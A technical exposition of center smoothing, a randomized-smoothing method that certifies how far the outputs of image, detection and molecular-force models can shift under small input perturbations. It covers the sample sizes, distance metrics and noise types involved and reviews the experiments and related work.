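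|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 87.0% | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 2.5 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% | above 100% |
| 3 | 99.87% | 99.91% | above 100% | above 100% |

At h = 2, about 15,000 of the distances are larger than R̂ with a million samples, but only four are with 10,000 samples. In the smaller sample, R̂ is the fifth-largest distance, so a few unusual outputs can determine the certificate.

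The pupil locator from the previous section shows how much each approximation loosens the bound. Suppose that σ = 0.5 and ε1 = 1, so h = 2, and that the noisy outputs follow a two-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 pixel in each direction. The exact center is the mean, and 97.7% of the outputs lie within 2.75 pixels of it, so Theorem 1 would give a bound of 5.5 pixels.

SMOOTH finds nearly the same center here, because some of its 10,000 outputs land very close to the mean. But the certificate must cover the worst case at x′, which raises the factor from 2 to 3 and the bound to 8.3 pixels. The slack and the sampling margin raise the bound further, to 8.7 pixels with a million samples and 11.7 with 10,000. With a million samples, most of the increase comes from β.

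### How large the input radius can be

A quantile above 100% does not exist, so CERTIFY fails when q exceeds 1. At h = 3 with a million samples, p is 0.9991 and q is 1.0007. Kumar and Goldstein mention this failure but don't calculate where it begins. It follows from setting q = 1 and solving for h:

h = Φ⁻¹(1 − √(ln(1/α2)/2m)) − Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ).

With the paper's settings, the largest usable h is about 2.82 for m = 1,000,000 samples and 2.01 for m = 10,000. The face-detection experiments used 10,000 samples and went up to h = 2, just below the limit.

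The limit matters because a large h is often an advantage. For a fixed input radius, a larger h means less noise, which usually makes the outputs less scattered. In Kumar and Goldstein's experiments, the certified output radii were smaller at higher h. In the pupil example, if the scatter is proportional to the noise and ε1 stays at 1, the certificate from a million samples is 12.2 pixels at h = 1, 8.7 at h = 2 and 8.3 at h = 2.5. It then rises to 9.2 at h = 2.8, because q gets so close to 1 that R̂ comes from the most extreme outputs.

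Much of this difficulty comes from the inequality rather than a shortage of data. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz margin is the same for every quantile, but a share close to 100% fluctuates much less between samples than a share close to 50%. The binomial distribution accounts for this because it gives the exact probabilities for such counts. Using it at h = 2 with 10,000 samples, CERTIFY could take roughly the 135th-largest distance instead of the fifth-largest. In the pupil example, the certificate would fall from 11.7 to 8.8 pixels, almost matching the result from a million samples.

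The same approach extends the range of h. The most cautious choice of R̂ is the largest of the m distances. This radius is too small only if all m outputs fall within a region that holds at most a share p of the distribution, which has probability at most pᵐ. Setting pᵐ = α2 gives the largest p that the sample can support. The limit on h then rises from 2.82 to about 4.28 for a million samples, and from 2.01 to about 3.15 for 10,000.

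A certificate at h = 3 takes about 3.4 million samples with the published margin and about 6,000 with the largest distance. Using the largest distance still cannot raise h indefinitely, because the share of outputs that may lie outside the ball shrinks very fast as h grows. At h = 5, this method would need about 36 million samples.

### What the 99% covers

The two failure probabilities add up to α1 + α2 = 0.01, so Kumar and Goldstein state that the certificate holds with probability at least 99% over two groups of random draws.

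α2 is the failure probability allowed for the m draws in CERTIFY. If those draws are unrepresentative, R̂ may be too small, and the certificate may be wrong for many perturbed inputs at once. α1 is the failure probability allowed for the two batches that SMOOTH draws at the perturbed input x′. If those batches are unrepresentative, z′ may be a bad center, and the output may land more than ε2 away even though R̂ is correct. The batches that SMOOTH draws at the clean input need no such allowance, because CERTIFY measures R̂ around whatever center they produce.

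Theorem 3 states that, with probability at least 1 − α1, the bound holds for all x′ within the input radius. But the proof covers one x′ at a time, and SMOOTH draws new noise each time it runs. An attacker who submits a thousand perturbed inputs gets a thousand chances at an unlucky draw, each with a probability of up to 0.5%. The real failure rate is probably much lower, because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and a bad center isn't necessarily far away. The proof also assumes that the noise is independent of x′. If a system reused the same noise for every input and an attacker knew that noise, the attacker could choose x′ to suit it, and the theorem would not apply.

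Running SMOOTH twice on the same photograph can give slightly different outputs because f̂ is random. The certificate covers this variation too, since x is one of the allowed values of x′.

If SMOOTH abstains at the clean input, there is no center to measure from and therefore no certificate. Otherwise, the guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 99%, SMOOTH either abstains at x′ or returns an output within ε2 of the clean one. An attacker who could force abstentions would therefore disable the model without violating its certificate.

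At the usual settings, such an attack has little chance of success. A ball centered on any one of the 10,000 outputs in the first batch, with that output's median distance as its radius, contains on average about half of the second batch. The standard deviation of this share is about 0.7 percentage points. These figures hold for every model and every input, except that ties between distances can make the share larger. The probability that the share falls below the 46.7% threshold is about two in a million. SMOOTH could have picked any of the 10,000 outputs, so for any input, the probability of abstention is at most 10,000 times that, or about 2%.

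If SMOOTH abstains, a system can run it again with new noise. This raises the chance of eventually returning a bad center from 0.5% to at most 0.5% divided by the probability that a run doesn't abstain. At an abstention rate of 2%, this limit is 0.51%.

### Running cost

At the usual settings, SMOOTH runs the base function 20,000 times per input, in two batches of 10,000. CERTIFY runs it another million times, in batches of any size, because it keeps only one distance per output. Kumar and Goldstein report that each input takes one to three minutes, depending on the base model, on a single Nvidia GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card from 2018. They certified fifty test inputs in each experiment, which would take 50 to 150 minutes at that rate.

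Of the million runs, 98% serve only to produce the certificate, so a user who needs just the smoothed output can skip them. The other 20,000 are needed for every input, including inputs that nobody has attacked. They may take a few seconds for the small networks in these experiments, but a model that needs one second per run would take more than five and a half hours to return a single output.

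## Which distances and which kinds of noise the method accepts

The proof requires an output distance that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. It also requires a limit on how far an input perturbation can lower the share of outputs inside a ball. These two requirements barely depend on each other, so a user can change either one and keep the other.

### What a distance may lack

A pseudometric obeys the same rules as a metric, except that two different objects may be at distance zero. The proof allows this, so Kumar and Goldstein accept pseudometrics. The certificate then guarantees less, because even a certified output radius of zero permits any change that the distance does not measure.

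Some distances depend on direction. For example, a radiologist comparing two outlines of a tumor might measure the area inside outline A but outside outline B, which differs from the area inside B but outside A. Kumar and Goldstein make such a distance symmetric by taking the sum or the maximum of the distances in the two directions. The sum and the maximum both obey the triangle inequality if the one-way distance does. Neither one-way distance exceeds the maximum, so a certified bound on the maximum also applies to each of them.

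The triangle inequality itself may hold only up to a constant factor γ of at least 1:

d(a, c) ≤ γ(d(a, b) + d(b, c)).

Squared distance on a number line, which violated the bound of Theorem 1 in the earlier example, satisfies this relaxed triangle inequality with γ = 2, because 2s² + 2t² − (s + t)² = (s − t)², which is never negative. In that example, the two sides of the inequality are equal, since 4 = 2(1 + 1).

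Each use of the triangle inequality in the proof now costs a factor of γ. Theorem 1 uses it once, so its bound rises from 2R to 2γR. The sampled version uses it twice. Two outputs in a ball of radius r₀ can be 2γr₀ apart instead of 2r₀, which raises the approximation factor β of the sample-point center from 2 to 2γ. The step from the old center to the new one then gives

d(f̂(x), f̂(x′)) ≤ γ(R̂ + 2γR̂) = γ(1 + 2γ)R̂.

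Kumar and Goldstein state this bound for Smooth-HD, and the same steps prove it for SMOOTH. The bound is the familiar 3R̂ when γ = 1 and 10R̂ when γ = 2.

### Distances for boxes, images and vectors

The Jaccard distance is a true metric, equal to 1 minus the intersection over union (IoU), which is the ratio of shared to total area. A certified output radius of 0.2 therefore guarantees an IoU of at least 80%. Kumar and Goldstein set the overlap to zero when a detector finds no box, which puts "no box" at distance 1 from every box. Since no Jaccard distance exceeds 1, the certificate is useful only if R̂ is below one third. At h = 2 with 10,000 samples, R̂ is the fifth-largest distance, so if just five noisy copies produce no box, R̂ is 1 and the certificate is useless.

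Total variation distance compares images by their local contrast. It subtracts one image from the other and adds up the absolute differences between neighboring pixels of the result. If one grayscale image is 0.3 brighter than the other at a single interior pixel, that pixel of the result differs from each of its four neighbors by 0.3, so the distance is 1.2. If the image is 0.3 brighter everywhere, the distance is zero. In a color image, a uniform shift in a single color channel also gives a distance of zero, so a certificate in this distance would not rule out a uniform red tint.

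Kumar and Goldstein put the largest possible total variation distance at 1,458 for the 28 by 28 pixel digits of the MNIST dataset and at 5,766 for the small color photographs of CIFAR-10. These figures allow at most 1 for each pair of neighbors, but a pair can contribute 2 when the two images are opposite checkerboards, because their difference alternates between +1 and −1. The true maxima are therefore 2,916 and 11,532.

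For vectors such as embeddings, direction often matters more than length. Angular distance is the angle between two vectors divided by π, and ranges from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. It is a pseudometric because vectors of different lengths have distance 0 if they point the same way. Cosine distance, 1 − cos θ for an angle θ, ranks pairs of vectors in the same order but violates the triangle inequality. It equals half the squared Euclidean distance between the vectors after scaling each to length 1, so it satisfies the relaxed version with γ = 2. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) applies center smoothing with cosine distance to maps of which pixels influenced a classifier.

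Perceptual distances compare images by features instead of pixels. The best-known one, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), passes both images through a deep network, such as the image classifier VGG, and normalizes the activations inside it. It then computes

d(I₁, I₂) = Σᵢ wᵢ(φ₁ᵢ − φ₂ᵢ)²,

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the two lists of activations and the wᵢ are fixed weights. According to Kumar and Goldstein, such distances agree well with human judgments of similarity. LPIPS is zero between different images with identical features, and the squares make γ equal to 2.

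| Distance | Different outputs at distance zero | Triangle inequality | Certified output radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | none | holds | 3R̂ |
| Total variation | images that differ by a constant | holds | 3R̂ |
| Angular | vectors with the same direction | holds | 3R̂ |
| Cosine | vectors with the same direction | relaxed, γ = 2 | 10R̂ |
| LPIPS | images with the same features | relaxed, γ = 2 | 10R̂ |

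### Taking the square root first

If no weight is negative, the factor for LPIPS can be lowered from 10 to 9. The square root of LPIPS is then the Euclidean distance between the two feature lists, with each feature multiplied by √wᵢ, so it obeys the full triangle inequality.

Taking the square root keeps all distances in the same order, so SMOOTH selects the same sampled output, its ball contains the same outputs, and CERTIFY stops at the same place in the sorted list. Only the value at that place changes, from R̂ to √R̂. The certificate for the square-root distance is 3√R̂, and squaring it gives a bound of 9R̂ on LPIPS.

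The gain comes from the last step of the proof, which adds a distance of √R̂ to one of 2√R̂. Squaring their sum gives 9R̂, while the relaxed inequality gives 2(R̂ + 4R̂) = 10R̂. The relaxed inequality is exact only when the two distances are equal. They are equal in Theorem 1, so both approaches give 4R there.

The same trick works for any measure that always rises or always falls as a metric increases. One converts R̂ to the metric, triples it and converts back. For cosine distance, the natural metric is the angle. If R̂ corresponds to an angle of 20°, the certificate is 60°, or a cosine distance of 0.5. Applying the factor 10 directly to the cosine distance gives a looser certificate of 0.60, or about 67°. Image engineers often report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls by 20 decibels whenever the Euclidean distance between two images grows tenfold. Tripling the distance lowers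 it by about 9.5 decibels, so if R̂ corresponds to 40 decibels, the certificate guarantees about 30.5.

### Noise other than Gaussian

CERTIFY uses the Gaussian bound only to compute the share p. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) points out that one can replace it with the bound for another noise distribution and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. Researchers have derived many such bounds for classifiers, and these apply to balls of outputs just as the Gaussian bound does.

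Uniform noise suits perturbations measured by the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates. If the noise in each coordinate is uniform between −λ and λ, the noisy copies of x fill a cube with sides of length 2λ, and those of x′ fill a shifted cube. When the ℓ1 distance between x and x′ is ε1, the cubes share at least a fraction 1 − ε1/(2λ) of their volume. A ball that contains a fraction p of the outputs for noisy copies of x therefore contains at least a fraction p − ε1/(2λ) of those for x′. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) uses this bound for models that return a set of plausible labels.

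Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−|t|/λ) in each coordinate. A shift with ℓ1 norm ε1 changes the noise density by a factor of at most exp(ε1/λ), so the share of outputs outside the ball grows by at most that factor. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) derives the same growth factor by adding up the effects of many tiny shifts.

A Gaussian certificate also covers ℓ1 perturbations, because the ℓ2 norm of a change never exceeds its ℓ1 norm. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves that the resulting radii for classifiers are tight against ℓ1 changes for all three distributions. The table shows the share of clean outputs that must lie in the ball for half of them to remain there after an ℓ1 perturbation of size ε1. Every column uses the same standard deviation σ, and the shares leave out the slack and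 the sampling margin.

| ε1/σ | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.9% | 84.1% | 87.8% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| 2 | impossible | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| 3 | impossible | 99.87% | 99.3% |

Uniform noise has the lowest required share for small perturbations, but it certifies nothing beyond ε1 = 1.73σ, where that share reaches 100%. A user can cover larger perturbations by increasing σ. In experiments with ImageNet classifiers, Yang and colleagues certified 55% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 with uniform noise, compared with 48% in earlier work with Laplace noise. At radius 4, the figures were 25% and 14%. The ranking may differ for center smoothing, where the outcome also depends on how widely each kind of noise scatters the outputs.

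Inputs made of zeros and ones need noise that flips bits. If the noise flips each bit with probability 0.2, an attacker who changes one bit can at most quadruple the share of outputs outside the ball. To keep more than half of the outputs inside after the attack, the ball must hold more than 87.5% of the clean outputs. Each further changed bit multiplies the possible growth by four, so the requirement rises to about 96.9% for two bits and 99.2% for three.

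A network of nodes and links can be represented with one bit for every pair of nodes, and almost all the bits are zero. Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,708 papers, has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes and some 10,000 links. Flipping every bit with probability 0.2 would add more than 700,000 false links. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore add each absent link with probability 0.001 and delete each existing one with probability 0.8. They used this noise to certify labels by majority vote, not with center smoothing.

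Zargarbashi and Bojchevski note that if an attacker may add five links and delete two, getting back to the clean network may require deleting five and adding two. When additions and deletions have separate limits, someone who receives a possibly altered network must therefore swap the limits before certifying how far its output lies from the clean network's output.

Center smoothing could also cover an attacker who controls every pixel in a small patch. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest this for image reconstruction but don't test it. The "noise" here hides most of the image. Suppose the model sees only a vertical band 19 pixels wide from an image 224 pixels wide, and the band may wrap around the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide touches 50 of the 224 possible bands, so it can alter at most 22.3% of the outputs. The ball must contain more than 72.3% of the clean outputs, whatever the attacker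 paints in the patch. With only 224 bands, one can run the model on all of them and avoid sampling error. But the model would have to reconstruct nearly the same picture from almost any narrow strip, which is difficult.

Perturbations bounded in the ℓ∞ norm remain hard to cover. This norm measures the largest change in any single coordinate, so an attacker can change every pixel at once, each by up to the limit. Yang and colleagues prove that smoothing methods that use only the probabilities of labels under noise cannot certify a classifier beyond an ℓ∞ radius proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of input coordinates. Center smoothing uses the same kind of information, so it probably has a similar limit. With Gaussian noise, ε1 must be 1.52 to cover a change of one brightness step out of 255 in every value of a 224 by 224 color image, and 12.2 to cover a change of eight steps.

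LPIPS works as an output distance but not as an input distance, because the method would then need a noise distribution whose overlap is known for any two images within a given LPIPS distance. Kumar and Goldstein leave attackers limited by perceptual or total variation distance to future research.

### Rotations and other symmetries

When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A model is equivariant to rotation if rotating its input rotates its output in exactly the same way. Many models for molecules have this property by construction.

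Schuchardt and colleagues argue that ordinary definitions of robustness fit such tasks badly. Rotating a molecule leaves it the same molecule, but can move its atoms much further than a small input radius allows. The forces on it should also change, so a large output distance does not indicate failure. Their definition lets an attacker perturb the input slightly and then rotate it by any amount, and compares the outputs after undoing the rotation.

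For an equivariant model, undoing the rotation in the output gives exactly the output for the perturbed but unrotated input, so an ordinary certificate for the small perturbation also covers the rotation. This requires that smoothing an equivariant model leaves it equivariant. Schuchardt and colleagues prove this by following a rotation through the three stages of center smoothing.

The density of Gaussian noise at a point depends only on the point's distance from the input. Rotation preserves distances, so the noisy copies of a rotated molecule have the same distribution as rotated noisy copies of the original. The base function then rotates all the outputs, by assumption. Finally, rotating the outputs turns the smallest ball that holds half of them into a ball of the same radius around the rotated center. No smaller ball can hold half of the rotated outputs, because rotating it back would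 produce a smaller ball for the original ones. So the center rotates too. (If several balls tie for smallest, the rule for choosing among them must also respect the rotation.)

The last stage works for any transformation that leaves the distance between outputs unchanged. For force vectors, this includes reflections and renumbering the atoms. It also works with the sample-point center, because all pairwise distances stay the same and so the same sampled output has the smallest median distance to the others. Two separate runs draw different noise, so their results have the same distribution but are not numerically identical.

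Changing the noise can destroy the symmetry. For example, uniform noise fills a cube, which no longer coincides with itself when turned by 45°. Schuchardt and colleagues list uniform and Laplace noise as compatible with translating the input and reordering its elements, but not with general rotations. The choice of summary also matters, because taking the median of each coordinate separately does not respect rotations in general. The mean does, but its certificate requires known limits on the outputs, which a force model doesn't naturally have.

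### Forces on atoms

Schuchardt and colleagues tested center smoothing with Gaussian noise on DimeNet++, a neural network that predicts the force on each atom of a molecule from the atoms' positions. Chemists use such predictions to simulate how molecules move. The data came from MD17, which has eight datasets, each with at least 133,770 configurations of one molecule. For each molecule, they trained five networks on 1,000 configurations without added noise, then certified the networks' predictions on another 1,000.

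They measured the input perturbation by the ℓ2 norm over all atomic coordinates together, and the output distance by the average length of the change in each atom's force vector. This average is a true metric, so the bound is 3R̂. The noise level was 1 femtometer (fm). For each configuration they drew 10,000 samples to choose the center, 10,000 to check it and 10,000 to find R̂, with the usual slack of 0.05 and a guarantee of 99%. The smoothed model never abstained.

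For perturbations between 0 and 2 fm, the average certified bounds were 2 to 13 times smaller than the networks' average test errors, which ranged from 0.19 to 0.74 kcal/mol/Å across molecules. The standard deviation of the results across the five networks was below 0.0003 kcal/mol/Å. The range stops at 2 fm because h can reach only about 2.01 with 10,000 certification samples.

The largest certified perturbation is about 2 femtometers (fm), or 0.00002 ångströms (Å). This is roughly the width of a proton, and about one 75,000th of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms (1.5 Å). Schuchardt and colleagues are concerned more with measurement errors and errors from earlier simulation steps than with attackers. But an error of 0.001 Å (100 fm), which would be very good for a measured atomic position, is about 50 times too large to be certified. The certificate does cover the rounding of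 a single coordinate in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is below 0.1 fm for positions of a few ångströms.

At this scale, the true forces hardly change either. A carbon–hydrogen bond has a stiffness of roughly 700 kcal/mol/Å², so stretching it by 2 fm changes the force on each of the two atoms by about 0.014 kcal/mol/Å. A smooth model can stay below the test error fairly easily under such small displacements.

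The comparison also depends on σ. When Schuchardt and colleagues raised it to 10 and 100 fm, both the largest certifiable perturbation and the average bound grew roughly in proportion. They attribute this to the model being nearly linear in a small region. A hundredfold increase in σ would turn bounds that were 2 to 13 times smaller than the test error into bounds about 8 to 50 times larger than it, for perturbations of at most 0.002 Å.

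Two other networks showed that accuracy and certified stability need not go together. SphereNet had lower test errors (0.45 to 1.4 kcal/mol/Å) than SchNet (0.51 to 1.89), but its certified bounds were much worse. For perturbations of up to 2 fm, SphereNet's average bounds ranged from 0.35 for benzene to 1.61 for malonaldehyde, while SchNet's ranged from 0.04 for ethanol to 0.12 for uracil.

Certifying one DimeNet++ model on 1,000 configurations took 10.5 hours, or about 38 seconds per configuration. The run covered 1,000 input radii, since each new radius only requires another quantile of the same distances.

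*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) uses "certification" for a different kind of check. It runs fourteen tests of physical plausibility on 64 pretrained models that predict energies and forces. One test moves the closest pair of atoms from compression to separation and looks for jumps or kinks in the force. This covers movements far larger than 2 fm, but it checks only the scanned points along one line and guarantees nothing about the positions around them. A complete run takes 35,000 to 42,000 model evaluations, compared with the 30,000 that Schuchardt and colleagues used for a single configuration.

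## Results on image reconstruction, super-resolution and generative models

Kumar and Goldstein certified models that produce images in all their experiments except one, which used a face detector that outputs boxes. Some of the image models compress and rebuild small pictures, some reconstruct them from a few measurements, and one generates new pictures. Reconstructing pictures from measurements is a simplified version of what a medical scanner does, where a small disturbance can have serious consequences.

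### Invented detail in medical scans

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures the strength of many spatial frequencies, and software computes a picture from them. Measuring all the frequencies would take hours, so scanners record only some of them. Many different pictures fit these incomplete measurements. A neural network produces one of them using patterns it learned from other scans, but it may add a structure that the patient doesn't have or remove a real one. Researchers call both errors hallucinations.

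An attacker can deliberately cause hallucinations. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) showed this for two networks, U-Net and E2E-VarNet, in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*. They took a network's own reconstruction of a brain or knee and drew a short white line in the middle. They then used a 150-step search to alter the scanner measurements, each by at most 10⁻⁶, until the network produced an image with the line in it.

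The table compares clean and attacked scans by their peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when two images are more alike. The third column is for images computed by a simple inverse transform, without a network.

| Network | Scans | Without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | knee, one receiver coil | 55.6 dB | 34.2 dB |
| U-Net | knee, several coils | 50.4 dB | 28.5 dB |
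| U-Net | brain, several coils | 61.7 dB | 26.0 dB |
| E2E-VarNet | knee, several coils | 50.7 dB | 31.7 dB |
| E2E-VarNet | brain, several coils | 60.1 dB | 41.7 dB |

For brain scans, U-Net lowered the ratio by about 36 decibels, so the difference between the two pictures grew about 60-fold relative to their brightness range. The damage often spread far beyond the white line. In knee scans taken with several coils, the shape of the joint tended to change.

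A hospital has no clean copy of an attacked scan to compare it with, so Buğday and colleagues tested whether comparing the network's picture with one from an older reconstruction method could detect the attack. The comparison scores for clean and attacked scans overlapped almost completely. Buğday and colleagues conclude that the problem needs certified defenses or detectors, because attackers have repeatedly found ways around detectors without guarantees.

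The experiment is limited evidence of what happens in hospitals. Buğday and colleagues themselves judged which structures looked like plausible anatomy. They also suggest that ordinary scanner noise could cause the same errors, but a perturbation found by 150 steps of optimization is very different from typical random noise. The review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) finds no conclusive evidence that neural networks are more sensitive to worst-case perturbations than the classical methods they replace, which are also vulnerable.

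Center smoothing could limit how far an attack moves a reconstruction. But if the smoothed network produces a brain image with a nonexistent groove from unaltered measurements, the certificate only limits how far an attack can move the output from that incorrect image.

### Rebuilding digits and small photographs

Kumar and Goldstein's models reconstruct an image from MNIST (784 values) or CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) from 256 measurements. Each measurement is a weighted sum of all the pixel values, with random Gaussian weights. The attacker changes the measurements, not the image, so center smoothing also adds its noise to the measurements. This matches the threat to a scanner, where a disturbance would enter between the sensor and the software. However, a real MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies instead of random sums, and its images are much larger.

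The second kind of model is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Here the attacker changes the input image. Kumar and Goldstein certified the whole autoencoder, from input image to rebuilt image, although one could also certify its two halves separately. In the first version of their paper, the list had 128 or 256 numbers for MNIST and 256 or 512 for CIFAR-10.

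The input radius ε1 ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 in both tasks. The random weights are scaled so that the measurements have about the same ℓ2 norm as the image. That norm is roughly 9 for a typical MNIST digit and 30 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, so a perturbation of size 1.0 is about 11% of the signal for the digit and 3% for the photograph.

The smoothing noise is much larger than the input radius. At h = 2, an input radius of 1.0 requires σ = 0.5, and noise at that level has a typical norm of 8 over 256 measurements. In the autoencoder experiment, it has a norm of 14 over the 784 pixels of a digit, more than the norm of the digit itself. The models must remove most of this noise to produce stable outputs. Kumar and Goldstein trained each model with noise at the same level they later used to certify it.

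They measured changes in the output by total variation distance, which adds up differences in local contrast. This distance is especially sensitive to leftover noise because independent noise in neighboring pixels creates contrast everywhere. Suppose a model passed the noise through. At σ = 0.5, two outputs would differ by about 0.8 for each pair of neighboring pixels. Tripling this gives a certificate of about 2.4 per pair, which would be useless because two images cannot differ by more than 2 per pair. At σ = 0.1, the certificate would be about 0.5 per pair, or a quarter of the maximum.

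Kumar and Goldstein repeated the experiments with angular distance and found similar trends. Pixel values are never negative, so two images can be at most 90° apart, which is an angular distance of 0.5. A certificate is therefore useful only if R̂ is below one sixth, or 30°.

### Comparison with averaging

For Euclidean distance, Kumar and Goldstein compared their certificates with a bound for mean smoothing, which returns the average of the noisy outputs. Adva Wolf had derived this bound in 2019 in work on medical image reconstruction. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the average can move by at most

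√d · erf(h/(2√2)),

where d is the number of output values and erf is the error function, a rescaled version of Φ. At h = 2, the error function equals about 0.68. The bound is then 19.04 for MNIST and 37.69 for CIFAR-10. It stays the same for every ε1 in the experiment because Kumar and Goldstein raised σ in proportion to ε1.

The certificates from center smoothing remained below these values for both kinds of model, both datasets and every ε1. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because a Euclidean distance of 19.04 between two MNIST images corresponds to a typical change of 0.68 per pixel, out of a maximum of 1. The bound is this high because it must hold for every input and for any model with outputs in that range, while center smoothing measures how a particular model behaves around one image.

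Center smoothing stays below the bound only if R̂ is less than about 6.3 for MNIST and 12.6 for CIFAR-10, which in both cases is a typical difference of 0.23 per pixel value. A model that passed its input noise through unchanged would meet this condition only up to about σ = 0.16 (ε1 = 0.32). The autoencoders met it up to ε1 = 1.0, so they must have removed much of the noise.

The comparison would change for small h. If ε1 shrinks while σ stays fixed, the averaging bound approaches zero, but the center smoothing certificate does not, because R̂ must still cover more than half of the noisy outputs. With σ = 0.5 and ε1 = 0.05, the averaging bound for MNIST falls to about 1.1. Center smoothing could match this only if R̂ were below 0.37, or about 0.013 per pixel.

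The first version of the paper contains a similar comparison for a network that marks five points on a face. It gives the averaging bound at h = 1 as 538.8 pixels, but this is an arithmetic error. For photographs of 178 by 218 pixels, the largest possible norm of the ten coordinates is

√(5 · 218² + 5 · 178²) ≈ 629,

not 1,407 as the paper states. The correct bound is about 241 pixels, so center smoothing had a harder target to beat than the comparison suggests.

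### How much smoothing changes an ordinary output

A certificate would be of little use if smoothing badly degraded the image, so Kumar and Goldstein measured the smoothing error, the distance between the base output and the smoothed output on the same clean input. The median smoothing error over about fifty inputs stayed well below ε2 throughout.

The way ε2 is calculated makes this result very likely, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. A ball of radius R̂ around the smoothed output contains most of the noisy outputs. If the base output on the clean input also lies in this ball, as one would expect, the smoothing error is at most R̂, which is one third of ε2, or one tenth in the LPIPS experiment.

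The smoothing error also omits any quality lost in training. A network trained to handle heavy noise may produce blurrier pictures than one trained on clean images. If so, its base and smoothed outputs will both be blurry, and the distance between them can still be small. Comparing both outputs with the original picture, and with the output of a network trained without noise, would show the full loss.

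Kumar and Goldstein trained autoencoders and reconstruction models without noise to find out how much noisy training contributed. Both the smoothing error and the certified output radius were worse. The certificates were still non-trivial, so the guarantee does not depend entirely on noisy training. This matters for anyone who wants to certify an existing model without retraining it.

### Certificates for image generators

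BigGAN is a neural network that generates images of objects from an ImageNet category and 128 random numbers, called latent variables. Kumar and Goldstein certified a version that produces images of 128 by 128 pixels. The attacker tries to make the image look very different by changing the latent variables slightly. Kumar and Goldstein measured the difference with LPIPS, which compares images using features from another network.

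The input radius in this experiment was only 0.01 to 0.05. If the latent vectors come from a standard normal distribution, as in BigGAN's training, their typical norm is √128, or about 11.3. The largest certified perturbation is less than half a percent of that norm. Two latent vectors drawn at random are usually about 16 apart, more than 300 times the largest radius.

LPIPS also makes the certificate grow quickly with ε1. A generator is nearly linear over such short distances, so doubling the noise roughly doubles the differences between features. LPIPS squares these differences, so the distance roughly quadruples. At a fixed h, raising ε1 from 0.01 to 0.05 should increase ε2 about 25-fold. The relaxed triangle inequality enlarges the certificate further, from 3R̂ to 10R̂.

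The slack for this experiment is misprinted as Δ = 0.8, which matters little if the intended value was 0.08. At h = 1, the ball would then have to contain 88.5% of the outputs before adding the sampling margin, compared with 87.0% for the usual slack.

Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, certified the likelihood that a variational autoencoder assigns to an image, rather than how much the images it generates can change. An attacker may try to change an ordinary image slightly so that the model treats it as very unlikely. Condessa and Kolter derived a lower bound on the model's likelihood estimate under such an attack, and trained the model to raise that bound. This made the models substantially more robust on simple examples.

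*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) studies generated images, but only along a line between two latent vectors. If both ends of the line produce faces with glasses, for instance, the method proves upper and lower bounds on the fraction of points between them that also do. Center smoothing covers movement in every direction, but over a much shorter distance, and its certificate bounds the change in LPIPS distance instead of how often an attribute such as glasses appears.

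### Face detection

A certificate is much easier to interpret when the distance has a plain meaning, as it does in face detection. Kumar and Goldstein applied center smoothing to MTCNN, an existing face detector, on celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset. An attacker might try to shift the box around a face, or make the detector miss the face, so that a recognition system can't identify the person.

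A certified output radius below 0.2 in Jaccard distance guarantees an overlap of more than 80% and rules out a missing box. The designer of a recognition system could compare this guaranteed overlap directly with the overlap that the next stage requires.

### Super-resolution

Super-resolution models turn a small or blurry image into a larger, sharper one. They have to fill in plausible detail, so they have much the same problem as MRI networks. The abstract of the first version of Kumar and Goldstein's paper mentions super-resolution as an area where models have vector outputs, but neither that version nor the published one contains a super-resolution experiment. The experiments in the first version cover face landmarks, autoencoders and reconstruction from measurements.

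These models are vulnerable to attack. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compared several networks and found that ESRGAN, which is designed to produce realistic texture, was the most vulnerable. It also calculated a robustness index for each network by measuring how sharply the output changes at randomly chosen points near an image. The index agreed well with the damage from actual attacks, but because it is estimated from a sample of points, it doesn't rule out a worse perturbation elsewhere.

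*Universal Robustness via Median Randomized Smoothing for Real-World Super-Resolution* (Chaouai and Tamaazousti, 2024) introduced a later method, CertSR, with "Cert" for "certified". It trains ESRGAN on noisy images and takes the median of its outputs separately for each pixel. By the theory of median smoothing, after a perturbation of size ε, each pixel's new median must lie between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) quantiles of its original noisy values. At ε = σ, these are the 15.9% and 84.1% quantiles.

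Chaouai and Tamaazousti state this result but report no intervals for any image. They evaluate CertSR only by how closely its images match the correct high-resolution ones. Under an attack by projected gradient descent, a standard iterative search, CertSR's average LPIPS distance from the correct images was 0.24, compared with 0.83 for ESRGAN. A model trained against that attack also scored 0.24. Under a simpler one-step attack, a model trained against that attack did better than CertSR, scoring 0.19 compared with 0.27.

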